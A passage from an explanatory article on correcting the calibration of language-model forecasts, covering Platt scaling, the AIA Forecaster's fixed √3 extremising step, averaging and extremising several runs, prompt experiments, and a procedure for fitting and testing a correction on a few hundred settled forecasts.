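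Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it can't correct every pattern of errors. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which it leaves forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, but this flexibility also makes it more likely to fit noise. With enough data, the choice between the two methods may hardly matter. Both had a Brier score of about 0.076 on 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), though the probabilities being recalibrated didn't come from a language model.

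### What a curve can't repair

If a is positive, the curve keeps forecasts in the same order. It can correct reliability, but it can't make a model better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were no better than the score for always answering 50%. Their probabilities were mostly too low, so they leaned towards "no" rather than being underconfident, as the paper calls them, and correcting them means shifting the probabilities up. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of models trained for the task,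 but it left their AUROCs unchanged, below the best trained model's 0.82.

Recalibration also can't separate forecasts that a model has pushed to the same extreme, as in the earlier example of 99% forecasts for events with true chances of 55% and 95%. If the two kinds of event are equally common, the best correction turns every 99% into 75%, for a Brier score of about 0.19. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would score about 0.15. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so no value of a changes them. In practice, one replaces them with values such as 1% and 99% before fitting.

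The curve describes one model on one kind of question, and it can become wrong if either changes. The AIA Forecaster is the best-known example of a correction that worked, and a later test by a team that included one of its authors shows how such a correction can fail.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3, search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches. If its confidence in its own forecast is high, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. The last step moves the result away from 50%.

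The researchers added this step because they concluded that language models' forecasts stay too close to 50%. For example, a model might give 60% when the true probability is 85%. They suspect preference tuning is the cause but don't test this. One of their two examples is convincing. In its reasoning, o3 put a swimming record's chance of surviving any given week at over 99%, but it then forecast 97% to allow for unknowns. The other example is a 60% forecast that a bond index would rise over a month. The index did rise, but it had risen in about 61% of past months, so this doesn't show that 60% was too low.

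To avoid overfitting, they set a to √3 (about 1.73) instead of fitting it to their own data. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed this value in 2022 for combining experts' forecasts. With it, the correction turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. The table compares this correction with fitted ones, using Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older benchmark |
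|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaging the log-odds, then scaling | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 without correction and 0.1076 with the fixed correction, an improvement of 0.0064, or 6%. But 0.1076 is also the score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor and scored 0.1125 before correction. If the table's figure includes the supervisor, the correction accounts for only 0.0049 of that improvement. Alur and colleagues give no error margin for this gain. Platt scaling fitted on the older benchmark kept only about half of the benefit.

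Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% lowers the average Brier penalty only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time (the midpoint), which they evidently did on these questions.

Scaling would also have improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions, with the best results at a = 1.72. Those forecasts came from people, so preference tuning can't be the only reason why pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 helps on this benchmark.

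A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same factor of √3 to GPT-5.1 with a search tool, on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) fitted Platt scaling instead and found small gains for Kimi K2.5 in preliminary tests, but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A factor of √3 is therefore a poor default for a new model.

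### Averaging several forecasts

A model that answers the same question ten times may find different articles and give ten different probabilities. Averaging them is better than picking one at random. If the forecasts are p₁ to p_K, their mean is m and the outcome is y, then

average of (pₖ − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of the forecasts

The mean of several forecasts has a lower Brier penalty than the forecasts have on average, and the difference is exactly the variance of the forecasts, whether or not the event happens. For example, if the event happens, forecasts of 60% and 90% have penalties of 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their mean, 75%, has a penalty of 0.0625, which is lower by their variance, 0.0225.

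Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114 in Alur and colleagues' study and from 0.152 to 0.142 in Yuan and colleagues' study. If the runs' random errors are independent, averaging five runs gives 80% of the gain available from unlimited runs, and averaging ten gives 90%.

Averaging can also pull the result away from the best forecast. Murphy's system made five forecasts of whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One was 28%, based on the site's use of static map images, which can take years to update. The average was 57%, and the site didn't make the change in time. Scaling by √3 would have made the forecast worse by raising it to 62%.

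Having another model weigh the runs has given mixed results. Alur and colleagues' supervisor scored slightly better than the simple average when it could search (0.1125 compared with 0.1140), and worse when it could only read the forecasts (0.1168). Murphy tried their method and found it worse than averaging. In *SocietyBench* (2026), three frameworks that organise a model into several cooperating agents all worsened its overall score, mostly by harming calibration.

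Yuan and colleagues had more success with a small model that they trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on about seven related questions and revise the probabilities. It lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.6%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Without the reasoning, the small model lowered the score by only 2.7%. A version that read ten runs on the same question lowered it by 8.9%, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing lines of reasoning, and little from making related forecasts consistent.

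Combining different models may help more than running one model repeatedly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pairs of models with single models in 16 groups, after Platt scaling. In most groups, the best pair did better than any of the single models. But picking the best pair in each group may exaggerate the advantage.

### When to push an average outwards

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 80%. Extremising moves the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes it as the usual remedy for underconfident averages and medians. In this example the right value of a is 2, which squares the odds of 4 to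 1 to give 16 to 1.

If both forecasters had read the same article, 80% would already be the right answer, and extremising it would make it overconfident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, 2017) also finds that the best combination isn't always more extreme than the average. Ten runs of one model usually share most of their information, so they justify less extremising than ten independent experts would.

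A simple formula shows how forecasters can be overconfident individually and underconfident as a group. Suppose that whenever one forecaster's probability rises by 10 points, the observed frequency rises by 10 × s points. A calibrated forecaster has s = 1, and an overconfident one has a lower s. If K such forecasters vary equally from question to question and their forecasts have a correlation of r, the slope for their average is

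s × K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With s = 0.8, ten forecasters and r = 0.7, the slope is 1.10. Each forecaster exaggerates, but their average is slightly too cautious.

This probably explains little of the AIA result. The gain from averaging implies that AIA's runs typically differed from their mean by about 6.5 percentage points. If forecasts varied by about 30 points from question to question, the correlation between runs was about 0.95. Averaging ten runs would then raise the slope by only 5%.

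Two other differences may explain more of the contrast with the overconfident models in KalshiBench:

- The KalshiBench models had no news, while the AIA agents could search. If search makes a model's forecasts more accurate but hardly changes how far they are from 50%, an overconfident model can become underconfident.
- ForecastBench has many questions with nearly certain answers. Murphy calculated that swimming records in its questions survived 99% of the time, and that the vaccines it asks about were almost never ready by the deadline. On such questions, a habit of allowing a few per cent for surprises produces underconfidence.

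The two tests also used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Anyone using a new model has to measure the direction of its error.

### Can a better prompt do the same?

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 ForecastBench questions with each prompt, without search. The table shows estimated changes in the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements.

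| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Consider how often the event happens in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the forecast has failed (a premortem) | −0.008 |
| Quantify the uncertainty | −0.006 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Start with a prior and update it by Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
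| Propose several answers and select the best | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful prompts had a statistically significant effect. A simpler analysis also favoured the prompts about similar cases and base rates, but it did not account for all four models answering the same questions. With 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 0.01.

The warning about overconfidence hardly changed the forecasts, which were on average 13.7 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. The Bayesian prompt raised this distance to 19.9 points, apparently without giving the models better reasons for the added confidence.

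Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the combinations reliably helped. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

Igoe and colleagues got similar results in 2026 when they told models to assume a 50% prior, the correct base rate. Calibration improved modestly, but the models got worse at ranking the hypotheses. Asking for a base rate takes almost no effort and may help a little, but it can't replace checking the forecasts against outcomes.

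### What to do with a few hundred settled forecasts

Suppose you have 300 forecasts from one model, all made with the same prompt and search tool.

1. Keep only questions whose scheduled end date has passed. Otherwise, events that happened early will be overrepresented. Replace 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.
2. Sort the forecasts by date, and use the oldest 200 for fitting and the newest 100 for testing. Remove any fitting question that settled after the first test forecast, and keep all forecasts about one event in the same set. Murphy warns that results may look too good if forecasts of the same question at other dates remain in the fitting data.
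3. Fit a and b on the older set by maximising the average log score. Most statistical software can do this as a logistic regression of the outcomes on logit(p). With 200 independent forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a has a standard error of about 0.15, so a fitted value of 1.2 is compatible with no error at all. For separate curves by topic, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* suggests a compromise: give a topic's own values a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of settled questions, and give the rest of the weight to the overall values.
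4. Without changing the curve, apply it to the test set and compute the Brier score before and after. Resample whole events a few thousand times to get a 95% interval for the difference, and report that interval with the result.
5. If the interval includes zero, don't conclude that the correction is useless. Suppose a model says 90% when the right answer is 82%. Correcting this improves the Brier score by only 0.006 on average, and it takes about 370 independent test questions for that gain to reach two standard errors. A hundred can reveal only larger errors.
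6. If the correction helps, refit it on all 300 forecasts before using it on new questions. Start again when the model, the prompt, the search tool or the type of question changes.
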